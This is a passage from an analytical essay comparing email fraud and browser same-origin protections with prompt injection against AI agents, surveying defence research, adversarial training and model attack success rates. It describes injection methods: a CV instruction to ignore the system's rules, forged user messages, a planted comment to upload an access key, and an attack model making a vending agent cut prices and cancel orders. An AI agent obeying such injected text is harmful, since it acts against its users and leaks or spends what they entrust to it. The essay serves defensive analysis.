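On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Which email people received mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a fake message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about vacation policy. One trained group did slightly worse than the control group on the vacation email. The hospital also required a yearly security course, but employees who had taken it recently did no better than those who were overdue.

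The share of employees fooled at least once kept rising, from 9.7% in the first month to 56% by the eighth. Avoiding one email was a poor predictor of avoiding the next. Ho and colleagues infer that a patient attacker could eventually fool a large fraction of an organisation.

The training did little partly because hardly anyone absorbed it. Employees saw it only if they clicked on a simulated phishing email, more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% were formally completed. Employees who finished interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but Ho and colleagues caution that people who finish a training page may be more careful to begin with. So the trial is strong evidence against training as organisations usually deliver it, but weaker evidence against training in general. It also counted clicks, which don't always lead to theft.

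To run the trial, the hospital had to exempt the simulated emails from its mail filter. Staff set up the exemption wrongly for part of the control group in two of the months, and Microsoft's filter quarantined nearly all of the test emails sent to those employees. The filter did far more against these particular emails than the training did. Apart from this mistake, the trial measured how people treat messages that have already got past the filters, which is also when business email compromise succeeds.

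### Who pays for the rest

In the email fraud cases the FBI describes, the loss first falls on whoever sent the money, such as a home buyer or a city government. How much they recover depends on how quickly they notice and on their bank. The FBI tells victims to ask for a recall immediately and warns that banks' policies differ. Insurance, contracts and national law can later shift some of the loss, but the FBI doesn't describe the company that delivered the fraudulent email paying any of it.

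An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 it stepped in on 3,900 frauds of all kinds and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take, or 58%. That is a high rate for the cases that reached the team, but the sum is only about 3% of all losses reported that year.

The Missouri case shows how these recoveries work. The FBI got the receiving account frozen. The following month, a city government in Oregon fell for a different email and wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank contacted the city's bank to check the instructions and found that they were fraudulent, and the city's bank recalled the money. Every email defence had failed by then, but a delay in the payment system gave the receiving bank time to question the transfer.

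This way of sharing out losses probably helps explain why tolerance of email fraud has been so stable. An average loss of $123,000 can be catastrophic for a victim, but the victims are scattered, they lose money on different days, and none of them can change how email works. Mail providers could change more, and they have reasons to improve their filters, since customers dislike fraud, but a payment to a criminal doesn't directly cost them anything. Everyone else enjoys open email at little visible cost. Annual losses have stayed near $3 billion, so no single year has brought a shock large enough to unite the people who could demand something different.

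### How browsers came to run strangers' code

Early web pages were documents. In 1995 Netscape added JavaScript, a language for small programs that arrive with a page and run as soon as it opens. At first these programs did simple tasks, such as checking a form before the reader sent it. Maps, webmail and online documents are now large programs that the browser fetches in the same way, so removing scripts would remove those services too. Asking visitors to approve scripts site by site would not help much, because they cannot judge a program before running it.

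Browsers therefore run the code but limit what it can reach, depending on where it came from. The same-origin policy stops one website from reading or changing another's data. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, explains that browsers keep content from different origins apart so that a malicious site can't interfere with an honest one. An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port number at the start of a web address.

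Suppose a user logs in to https://bank.example. The bank's site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests so that the bank can identify the customer. In another tab, the user opens https://prizes.example, an attacker's site. A script on that page makes the browser request https://bank.example/statement.

The browser may send that request and may attach the bank's cookie. If it does both, the bank's server treats the request as coming from a logged-in customer and returns the statement. Before handing over the reply, the browser compares the script's origin with the reply's. The host names differ, so it does not let the script read the statement. A script from the bank's own page could have read the same reply. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* points out that without this rule a malicious page could read a visitor's Gmail, because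 the browser would fetch the mail in the visitor's own session.

The browser only had to compare two addresses, without determining whether the prize page was honest or what its script was meant to do. This makes the same-origin policy a deterministic safeguard, so a cleverly written script can't get around it.

The policy has gaps by design. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* explains that, broadly, one origin may send information to another but may not receive information from it. So the prize page might send the bank a request to transfer money, and the attacker wouldn't need to see the reply. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery. Banks can prevent it by putting a secret random value in their transfer form and refusing any transfer without it. The attacker's page can't read the bank's form, so it can't learn the value. Newer browser rules also withhold some cookies from requests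 that start on another site.

### Sandboxes and Site Isolation

The same-origin policy depends on the browser to enforce it, and browsers have many bugs. Around 2009, many browsers began to sandbox the processes (separate running programs) that display pages. If an attacker used a bug to take over one of these processes, the operating system would still stop it from installing malware or opening the user's files.

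That protected the computer but did less for the user's accounts. Browsers often ran several websites in the same process, so an attacker who took over that process could read data from all of them. In *Site Isolation*, Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) counted 94 Chrome bugs reported between 2014 and 2018 that let an attacker get around the same-origin policy. The problem became more urgent with the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that exploit the way processors execute some instructions early to save time. With these attacks, a script could read other data in its process even if the browser had no bugs.

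Browser makers first tried to block the new attacks directly. They made the clocks available to scripts less precise, because the attacks depended on timing, and changed how browsers translate JavaScript into machine code. But researchers found other ways to build a precise clock, and some of the changes slowed certain programs by up to 15%. New variants also kept appearing, and Chrome's engineers concluded that they could not keep up this way.

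Site Isolation is designed on the assumption that an attack will succeed. Chrome runs each website in its own process and tries to keep other sites' sensitive data out of that process, so a script that reads everything it can reach gets little worth stealing. A more privileged part of the browser decides which data each process may receive, without relying on the process to identify its own site. Google turned this on for all desktop users in 2018.

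Site Isolation took almost 450,000 lines of code to build, but its effect on Chrome's memory use and speed was fairly small. Reis and colleagues compared equal-sized groups of Windows users with and without it over two weeks in October 2018. Chrome's total memory use was 9–13% higher with Site Isolation, at 685 megabytes rather than 610 for the median user, and the first content on a page took at most 2.25% longer to appear. Researchers reported two bugs that bypassed the same-origin policy in the six months after the launch, compared with nine in the six months before, and Site Isolation mitigated both of the new ones.

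The design also gives up some protection to keep existing websites working. Chrome separates whole sites, such as everything under example.com, instead of exact origins, because up to 13.4% of page loads change their origin while running. It also still lets a page include images and scripts from other sites, so an attack can reach those files. After the launch, researchers reported 14 bugs that involved stealing images or media this way.

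Makers of AI agents have a similar choice. They can train a model against each new injection, which is like making browser clocks less precise, or enforce a limit outside the model, which is closer to Site Isolation. Chrome's experience favours the limit, though Site Isolation worked partly because the engineers could find a boundary that most websites didn't need to cross.

### What confinement left unsolved

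Under the same-origin policy, a browser decides what a script can access based on the page it runs in. This protection fails when an attacker gets a script into a legitimate page, which is called cross-site scripting. Suppose a bank's site shows customers the reference line on each incoming payment. An attacker sends a customer a penny with a script in the reference line. If the site inserts that text into the page unchanged, the customer's browser runs it as part of the bank's own code, with full access to the customer's session. The origin check passes because the script did come from the bank's site.

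MITRE's latest yearly ranking, *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), puts cross-site scripting first, as the previous year's did. SQL injection, in which a program runs a stranger's text as a database command, is second. Both come from software treating data as instructions, and they still top the list decades after engineers learned how to prevent them. The remedy for cross-site scripting is to convert special characters so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. This works reliably, but a developer has to do it everywhere a site shows text from outside, and a single omission leaves the site open to attack.

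The ranking draws on 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025). It reflects the flaws that people find in software and gives little indication of how much money criminals make from them. MITRE links only seven cross-site scripting flaws to the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

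The damage is also limited to the affected site. A script that an attacker plants on a hobby forum can act as the user on that forum, but it can't read the user's bank statement in the next tab. Reis and colleagues place cross-site scripting outside the scope of Site Isolation, yet the separation between sites still limits how far such an attack can spread. Owners of individual websites have to tolerate a persistent flaw, but other sites are protected from it.

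### Why the two ended differently

Browsers could confine scripts because a browser can tell which site code came from, and because everything a script does passes through the browser, which can refuse a forbidden action without understanding the reason for it. DMARC gives mail servers similar information about where an email came from, but they have no similar control over what happens next. A fraudulent email takes effect through a person who already has the authority to send money, so no mail server could refuse the payment once the Missouri buyer had decided to make it.

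Organisations can put limits on the payment instead. A company might require two employees to approve any large transfer, or require a call to the supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. These rules work even when an email has fooled one employee, and the call between banks that saved the Oregon city's money was a check of this kind. Such rules are a form of containment, but each organisation has to adopt them and put up with slower payments. The same-origin policy, by contrast, came with the browser, and most people benefit from it without knowing it exists.

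AI agents share features with both email and web page scripts. Like someone reading email, an agent can fall for a message that contains nothing technically wrong. When an agent reads the attacker's prize page and then opens the bank's site, the request to the bank looks as if it came from the user, and the browser has no forbidden script to stop. The agent can carry information between two sites that the browser keeps apart under the same-origin policy, a risk that tests of agentic browsers have examined.

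An agent's actions pass through software, as a script's do, so ordinary code can block a transfer even if the model tries to make it. The difficulty is deciding which actions to block. A browser can identify each script's origin because it keeps scripts separate. An agent's sources usually reach the model mixed together, so when the agent decides to click a button, the decision doesn't include a record of which text prompted it. Designers of origin rules for agents are trying either to recover that information or to manage without it.

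### Where the email comparison fails

Email fraud usually takes time because someone has to open the message, believe it and make the payment, and there may be hours in which a colleague can object or a bank can ask a question. An agent can act on a message within seconds, even while its user is asleep. Makers can require approval for payments, and a bank transfer ordered by an agent takes as long to settle as one ordered by a person. But these delays only protect things that can be recalled, such as money that a bank can freeze, and a confidential document cannot be recalled once an agent has sent it to an attacker.

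People also differ from one another in a way that copies of a model do not. The most successful email in the San Diego trial still failed on about 69% of the employees who received it. Copies of the same model have identical internal settings, so an attack that works on one has a good chance of working on the others. It can still fail, because models' outputs vary from run to run and users give their agents different tasks and permissions. The email about a company restructuring that OpenAI tested worked only half the time, even when the user's request stayed the same.

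An attacker can also test emails on their own copy of a commercial agent before sending any to a company that uses it. The company would not see these tests, although the agent's maker might, whereas trying a hundred different emails on the company's accountant would alert the company long before the hundredth. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and the attacker could then send only the version that worked.

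Reuse changes the pattern of losses even if the average stays the same. If an attack on 10,000 users' agents has an independent 1% chance of working on each one, about 100 users would lose money, and the number would rarely go above 130. If the agents all share the same weaknesses, so that an attack has a 1% chance of working on all of them and otherwise works on none, the expected number of victims is still 100, but one attack in a hundred would hit all 10,000 users at once. Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Society has grown used to some 25,000 separate cases of email fraud a year, but that is a poor guide to how it would react to a large number of cases on the same afternoon.

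Defenders also benefit when agents share a model. The hospital had to reach nearly 20,000 people one by one, and its training changed their results by less than two percentage points. A maker that finds a way to resist an attack can update every copy of its agent, as OpenAI did after its resignation-letter demonstration. Whether the fix arrives in time depends on how soon someone notices the attack and how many agents it has reached by then.

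Losses caused by agents may not be shared out the way email losses are, either. A home buyer who wires money to a criminal has read the email and chosen to pay, so everyone else can easily treat the loss as the buyer's own. A user whose agent sends the money may never have seen the message or known about the payment. That user has a much stronger complaint against the company that built the agent. Unlike victims of email fraud, users with this complaint would all direct it at the same company.

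## Whether a language model can read text without being open to its instructions

The comparison with email depends on the premise that an agent's job is to read what strangers write, so nobody can remove the weakness and still have the agent do its job. That would follow if a language model could never read a text without being open to the instructions in it. Whether it can depends partly on how models work and partly on what the user wants, since some tasks need only a fact from the text, while others need the agent to follow instructions in it.

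### Why SQL injection has a fix and prompt injection may not

On 8 December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a post by David C, one of its technical directors, arguing that prompt injection is a permanent weakness of language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* starts with the comparison between the two attacks, which web developers often make, and argues that the comparison is dangerous.

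Programs give commands to databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by taking whatever a visitor types and pasting it into a command such as `find orders where name = '...'`. An ordinary visitor types `Smith`, but an attacker types `Smith' or '1'='1`. The first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns everybody's orders.

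A parameterised query prevents this. The developer sends the command with a gap where the name should go, and the database works out the command's structure before anything fills the gap. The typed text arrives separately as a value, so whatever it contains, the database will only look for a customer with that name. The developer doesn't have to recognise an attack, so the fix also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

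A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate hides an instruction in the CV to ignore the system's instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The developer can put labels around the CV, but the labels are tokens too, and the prediction depends on all the tokens together. David C sees labelling data, training models to prioritise instructions and detecting attacks as attempts to add this separation to a technology that doesn't inherently have it.

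The post therefore treats injection as a confused deputy problem. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as a program that can be tricked into opening another person's file, by making it check the requester's permissions first. A language model can't reliably make that check because it can't reliably tell whose request it is acting on, and David C calls the model "inherently confusable".

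David C assumes that some attacks will work. He advises developers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use, and to set limits in ordinary code. He also advises reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, an idea that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Logs of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". That would mean not building some agents, though David C doesn't name anything to do their work instead.

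The post describes SQL injection as rare in websites today, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults. This slightly overstates the improvement, since SQL injection still places high in MITRE's ranking. But developers can be certain of preventing SQL injection if they use parameterised queries throughout a program, and they don't yet have a method that reliable for preventing prompt injection in a language model.

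### Models can tell speakers apart, but they go by style

A model that only predicts the next token can still learn to predict different things depending on where a text came from. David C is therefore too quick to conclude that such a model makes no distinction between instructions and data. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models represent internally who is speaking.

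They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers that models use for different roles, such as the user, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the markers affected that activity.

When they ran it on a conversation about gardening with an open model, gpt-oss-20b, it gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, compared with 3% for the user's words. Removing all the markers lowered the reasoning's score only to 83%. Wrapping the whole conversation in user markers should have made everything register as the user's, but the reasoning still scored 85%, so its style had more influence than its label.

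An attacker can't change the real markers but can choose the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion of style with source was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This supports David C's practical advice about current models. It supports the word "inherently" less strongly, because models might go by source instead of style if companies trained or designed them differently.

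### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the idea into a definition. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task s, some data d and a probe x, which is a short extra request. They place the probe in the data, then in the instructions, and compare the model's outputs:

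separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ, and the score is the average of D over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero, because the joined text is the same whether the probe is in the instructions or in the data. A model that never acted on data would score high, because it would answer the probe only when the probe was in the instructions.

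Zverev and colleagues estimate the score by checking the output for a word that almost certainly shows the model answered the probe. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a comment about a product launch, the probe asks what a group of crows is called, and the word is "murder". They take the cases where the word appears when the probe is among the instructions, and report the share of those cases in which it doesn't appear when the same probe is among the data.

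Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2% on 9,160 examples testing whether they could separate instructions from text they were only meant to process. Within a family of models, the more capable one tended to score lower. A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had also helped generate the examples, and it still answered hundreds of probes (test instructions) placed in text it was only meant to process. Extra training raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50% of probes placed in their actual instructions, down from 67.8%.

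All of these models are now old, and Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't prove separation impossible. Their definition of separation is still useful, but it assumes that someone has sorted every piece of text into instruction or data before the model sees it.

### A label the attacker can't forge

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Normally the word "send" has the same embedding whether the user typed it or a web page contains it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token, meaning one the model should read but not take instructions from. The rotation is 90 degrees, applied to the numbers in pairs, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The software around the model decides which tokens to rotate based on where the text came from, so an attacker can type a fake marker into a web page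 but can't undo the rotation.

They trained six models this way on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. The models' separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of conventional versions, mostly with little change in the quality of their answers. The models still obeyed some injections. On one test the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, and on another only from 45% to 36%.

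In the ASIDE model examined most closely, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly from the first layer. The model therefore had this information but sometimes acted on the data anyway. A processor refuses to run memory marked "do not execute", whereas an ASIDE model has only learned to take the mark on data into account. The method also depends on knowing in advance which text is data, and the tests covered single exchanges, not long tasks.

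### What the impossibility proofs cover

Some researchers have tried to prove that no model can be completely safe. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) consider a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together, has no enforced label for either, and itself makes decisions such as which tools to use. They ask whether anything inside such a model could guarantee that these decisions depend only on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is worded or encoded.

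Their argument begins with the difficulty of telling where a text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible guess from the model's internal representation is wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if both sources produce the same pattern of representations and 1 if their patterns never overlap. At 0.9, the best guess at the source is wrong 5% of the time. Pant and colleagues point out that an attacker can express the same content in infinitely many ways, while training covers a finite number. Good behaviour on the training examples therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

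They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee the property. This doesn't show that a working attack exists against any particular model. It also sets no minimum success rate for attacks, so a model that failed once in a billion attempts would be consistent with the theorem. The point about finite training applies to almost anything that learns from examples. The property is also an odd test of safety, because a model that obeyed every injected command, however it was phrased, would satisfy the property.

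The theorem doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or systems in which outside software authorises each action. Pant and colleagues give ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for. ASIDE's models still followed injected instructions, so a design that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unsafe.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on filters that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. If such a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it cannot make every prompt safe. In the proof, each prompt has a danger score and counts as safe below 0.5. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, so there is a series of safe prompts that gets closer and closer to a prompt scoring exactly 0.5. Because the filter leaves every prompt in the series unchanged,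 it must also leave the prompt they approach unchanged, and that prompt is not safe.

The theorem shows only that a prompt on the threshold of being unsafe gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, Bhatt and colleagues need a further assumption about how steeply danger rises near that threshold. Their theorem doesn't apply to filters that simply block suspicious prompts, or to training, redesigned models, output checks and human review. These exceptions include the retraining and confirmation requests that OpenAI describes for Atlas.

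*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) examines filters meant to detect malicious prompts. An attacker encrypts a malicious message and hides it in the random choices used to write an innocent-looking prompt. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, but the model behind the filter can decode the message and carry it out. The proof constructs both the attacker and the model. It shows that no filter can be guaranteed to work for every model, but it doesn't show that any commercial model would decode such a message.

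A payment limit in ordinary code survives all three proofs, because it doesn't depend on the model or a filter judging the text correctly.

### Reading a price

Separating instructions from data helps only if the agent can do its job while ignoring the instructions it reads. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts test tasks into three groups by how much the user leaves to outside content. The tasks range from recording a new address that the user provides to doing everything on a to-do list at a web address. With no defence, attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time on the most open tasks, against 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two groups. Ma and colleagues think typical use falls towards the open end, since people delegate details instead of spelling them out.

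The premise that an agent must be open to instructions in the text it reads is weakest when the agent only needs a value from that text. Suppose a user asks for the price of a hotel room. Finding the price doesn't require the agent to follow any instructions on the hotel's page. A model with no tools can read the page and pass its answer to ordinary code that accepts only a number. Even if the page got the model to output an instruction to forward the user's email, the code would reject it. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, builds on a similar principle.

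The page can still give a false price. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that defences built to separate instructions from data don't work against misleading text that contains no instructions. The harm a false value does depends on how it is used. A wrong price in a list of hotels is a nuisance. But one of the tasks in Ma and colleagues' test is to pay a bill, and the file containing the bill supplies both the amount and the payee. An attacker who changes the payee can steal the money without writing any instructions. Code could block payments to anyone the user hasn't paid before, but then someone has to approve each new payee.

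### Finding the right form

In other tasks, the next step depends on what the agent reads. Suppose a user asks an agent to renew a parking permit on a council's website. The first page has a notice that residents' permits have moved, with a link. The linked page has an instruction to choose a zone before opening the form. The user couldn't have written out these steps beforehand, because each depends on the page before it. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on both the user's request and what the agent has encountered during the task.

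An agent that ignored every instruction in outside text would get stuck here because it would also ignore the council's directions. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier tests for leaving out such helpful instructions, and built a set of 60 open-ended tasks that includes them. A defence can score very well on a test where every instruction in outside content is an attack, and then fail on an ordinary website.

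*On Task, Off Track* (2026) proposes a more useful rule, under which outside content may inform and guide the task, but instructions in it can't by themselves authorise the agent to depart from what the user asked. Following the link to the form is part of renewing a permit, but emailing the user's contacts is not. Code can enforce some of this without interpreting the page, by keeping the agent on the council's site and switching off its access to email until the task is finished.

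The attacker can then steer the agent only to the links and buttons that remain available, but those could still do harm. For example, someone able to post on the council's site might direct the agent to a form that cancels the permit. So the premise is partly true for these tasks, because the text has to influence what the agent does, but only within the steps that the user's request allows.

### Doing what the manager's email asks

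The premise is strongest when the content legitimately carries a request. If a user tells an agent to do what a manager's email asks, an agent that perfectly separated instructions from outside content could not do the task, because the email is both. The agent has to judge whether the manager really sent the email and whether the user would want this request carried out.

Email authentication helps verify the sender's identity, but a criminal with the manager's password would pass. The rule about reducing privileges helps limit what each sender can request. An agent could do what the manager is entitled to ask, but much less for a stranger, such as giving out the office's opening hours. Neither measure resolves requests that would be proper if the claims in them were true.

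In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email in which the sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is real and refuse if an attacker invented it. If the agent has the same evidence in both cases, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. It then pays the attacker with probability p and refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − p. These error rates always add up to 1, so greater caution lowers one only by raising the other.

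Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that their theorem doesn't show that such a pair of cases exists in every deployment. If the agent can look up the approval in a trusted finance system, the two cases no longer look alike and the theorem doesn't apply. Some of their own attacks seem detectable in a similar way. They had a model write emails to trick an assistant into sending a reply the user hadn't authorised, and the model's most common method was to quote a forged earlier message from the user. A mail program keeps a record of what the user has sent, so ordinary code could often have exposed the forgery.

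A filter that sees only the email can't determine whether the assistant should reply, because that depends on what the user has delegated. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote pairs of emails that differed in one clause. One version claimed that the user's assistant already had authorisation to reply, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection filters told the versions apart about as well as guessing would.

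### Human assistants have the same problem

The theorem about the refund applies to any decision-maker, including a person. A human assistant who receives that email and can't check it must also risk either paying a fraudster or refusing a colleague. Companies employ assistants even though business email compromise costs billions of dollars a year. Plausible requests can fool agents too, but that alone isn't enough reason to stop using them.

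Agents may still be less safe than people. A human assistant can phone the department head and get evidence that distinguishes the two cases. The assistant also learns over time what the boss would and wouldn't want.

Agents can gain some of these advantages. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave three models authority over one kind of action and then sent them a request outside it. Without history, the models carried out the improper request in 30% to 36% of cases. After they had handled legitimate requests from the same sender, the rates fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4. In another test, explicit rules also helped. An email thread combined a permitted internal task with a message to an outsider that the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, but in 12% when the user had stated that external messages needed approval.

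But checking takes time, and an agent that referred every request to its user would save the user very little. A company can avoid some of this checking by moving requests out of email. If managers approved refunds by logging in to the finance system, code could verify the approval, and no model would have to judge whether the claims in an email were true. That would replace one part of the agent's work. But like workplace chat, this approach suits colleagues better than strangers making first contact.

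## Experiments on models trained to resist injected instructions

An agent that acts on other people's emails will sometimes follow instructions it shouldn't, as a human assistant would. If it did so rarely enough, its maker could leave it otherwise unrestricted and its users could ignore the risk. Developers have tried to make such mistakes that rare by training models to resist injected instructions and by filtering what the models read. Attack success rates fell sharply in 2026. But an agent that faces hundreds of attacks can still be likely to suffer a loss, even if each attack has a very small chance of success.

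### Training against an automated attacker

In adversarial training, developers attack a model as they train it and reward it for resisting. OpenAI's process for Atlas, which produced the resignation letter, runs in rounds. Whenever the automated attacker finds injections that fool the agent, OpenAI retrains the agent, prioritizing the attacks that still work, and the search starts again. OpenAI says the attacker led agents through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps and found strategies that the company's human testers had not.

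OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post from July, describes a larger version. OpenAI trained GPT-Red, a language model, to attack other models. In each exercise, it controls one part of what a defending model reads, such as a web page banner, an email body or a tool's output. It earns a reward for causing a predefined failure. The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, because a model rewarded only for resisting could learn to do nothing. Both sides train at the same time, so once the defenders can resist an attack, GPT-Red has to find a different one.

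By the end of its training, GPT-Red could successfully attack nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that the model became much more resistant to attack without losing any of its ordinary abilities.

OpenAI also recreated the scenarios from a public injection contest and compared GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 with those of human testers. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. An attacker with a strong model and plenty of computing power may therefore easily compromise a model that withstands human testers.

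In another trial, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, where it could watch what the agent did, and then used its attack on the live machine. The agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 to sell for $0.50 as well, and cancelled another customer's order.

Adversarial training can only teach a model about the attacks that its opponent finds. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that involve images or unfold over several messages. These gaps are significant because agents in real use look at screenshots and read long email threads, and they make it important to test a model on attacks that GPT-Red did not write.

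### Success rates in the 2026 system cards

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. The July 2026 figures below for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and for dots, always-on agents that run on it, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

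| Model or agent | Test | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's attacks, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks on coding, tool-using and computer-using agents, 15 attempts, safeguards on | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect injections, average for a single attempt | 0.21% |
| Dots | 16,600 attack emails among ordinary mail | None |

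Gray Swan is a security company that collects attacks through public contests. OpenAI's run used 1,810 of these attacks, which are meant to make an agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Opus 5 did better than Astra, but each company reported its own run, and the attacks and safeguards chosen may have differed.

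Both companies improved quickly. Opus 5's predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 5.5% on the Gray Swan test, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months before Astra, scored 27.0%. In late 2025, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, a lower rate than its competitors', according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time.

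Google has given outsiders less to go on. VentureBeat reports that its card for Gemini 3 contained no absolute success rates.

The kind of agent can matter as much as the model, so a buyer who knows only how a model performs in coding tests could badly misjudge the risk of letting it use a desktop. In tests from February 2026 that VentureBeat describes, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no extra safeguards. When it operated a computer through its screen, one attempt in six succeeded without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

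Companies' headline figures can also refer to a different problem. OpenAI reports in its post on GPT-Red that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. For instructions hidden in what an agent reads, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a failure rate of 3.77%, about 75 times as high. Astra's 0.21% should be compared with this second figure, and is a large improvement on it.

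Astra still seems to resist familiar attacks better than unfamiliar ones. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, at least one of 15 attempts would work about 3% of the time, yet Gray Swan's attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time. OpenAI tests Astra with GPT-Red, whose approach was also used in Astra's training, while Gray Swan's attacks came from outside the company. The tasks also differed, so the training may not explain the whole gap.

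The test of dots is the closest to ordinary email. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 simulated messages, including 166 written by a version of GPT-Red. The attacker had information about the agent's task and its rules for asking the user's permission. No attack succeeded, and in the records that OpenAI inspected, the agents commonly flagged suspicious requests and asked the user about them. GPT-Red also refined individual emails in response to what the agent did, but all 2,638 attempts failed.

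Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, because if attacks succeeded on 3% of inboxes like these, all 100 runs would still have about a 5% chance of showing no success. Human testers found weaknesses that the automated attacker had not found. OpenAI tightened the rules on asking permission and says this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It launched the product while still working on known vulnerabilities, because exploiting them usually took a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques.

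Anthropic's models have continued to improve since Opus 5. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, notes better resistance to indirect injection, but says that Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak at questioning claims of authorisation that it can't verify. That finding comes from a general assessment of the model's behaviour, but a model with this weakness might well pay the travel refund that a department head had supposedly approved. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

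### Capability alone does not bring resistance

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether greater intelligence alone makes models harder to fool. They gave 19 models from six families 40 tasks each, such as fixing faulty software or organising files, on an isolated computer where the model could run any command. They then planted one of 56 malicious instructions in something the model was likely to read, such as a file or a program's output. One planted comment told the model to upload a private access key.

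The researchers recorded 41,824 attacked runs, including 26,220 without any defence. In the undefended runs, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average according to a language model that judged the records, and 15.4% according to automatic checks for damage. By the first measure, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating it as robust.

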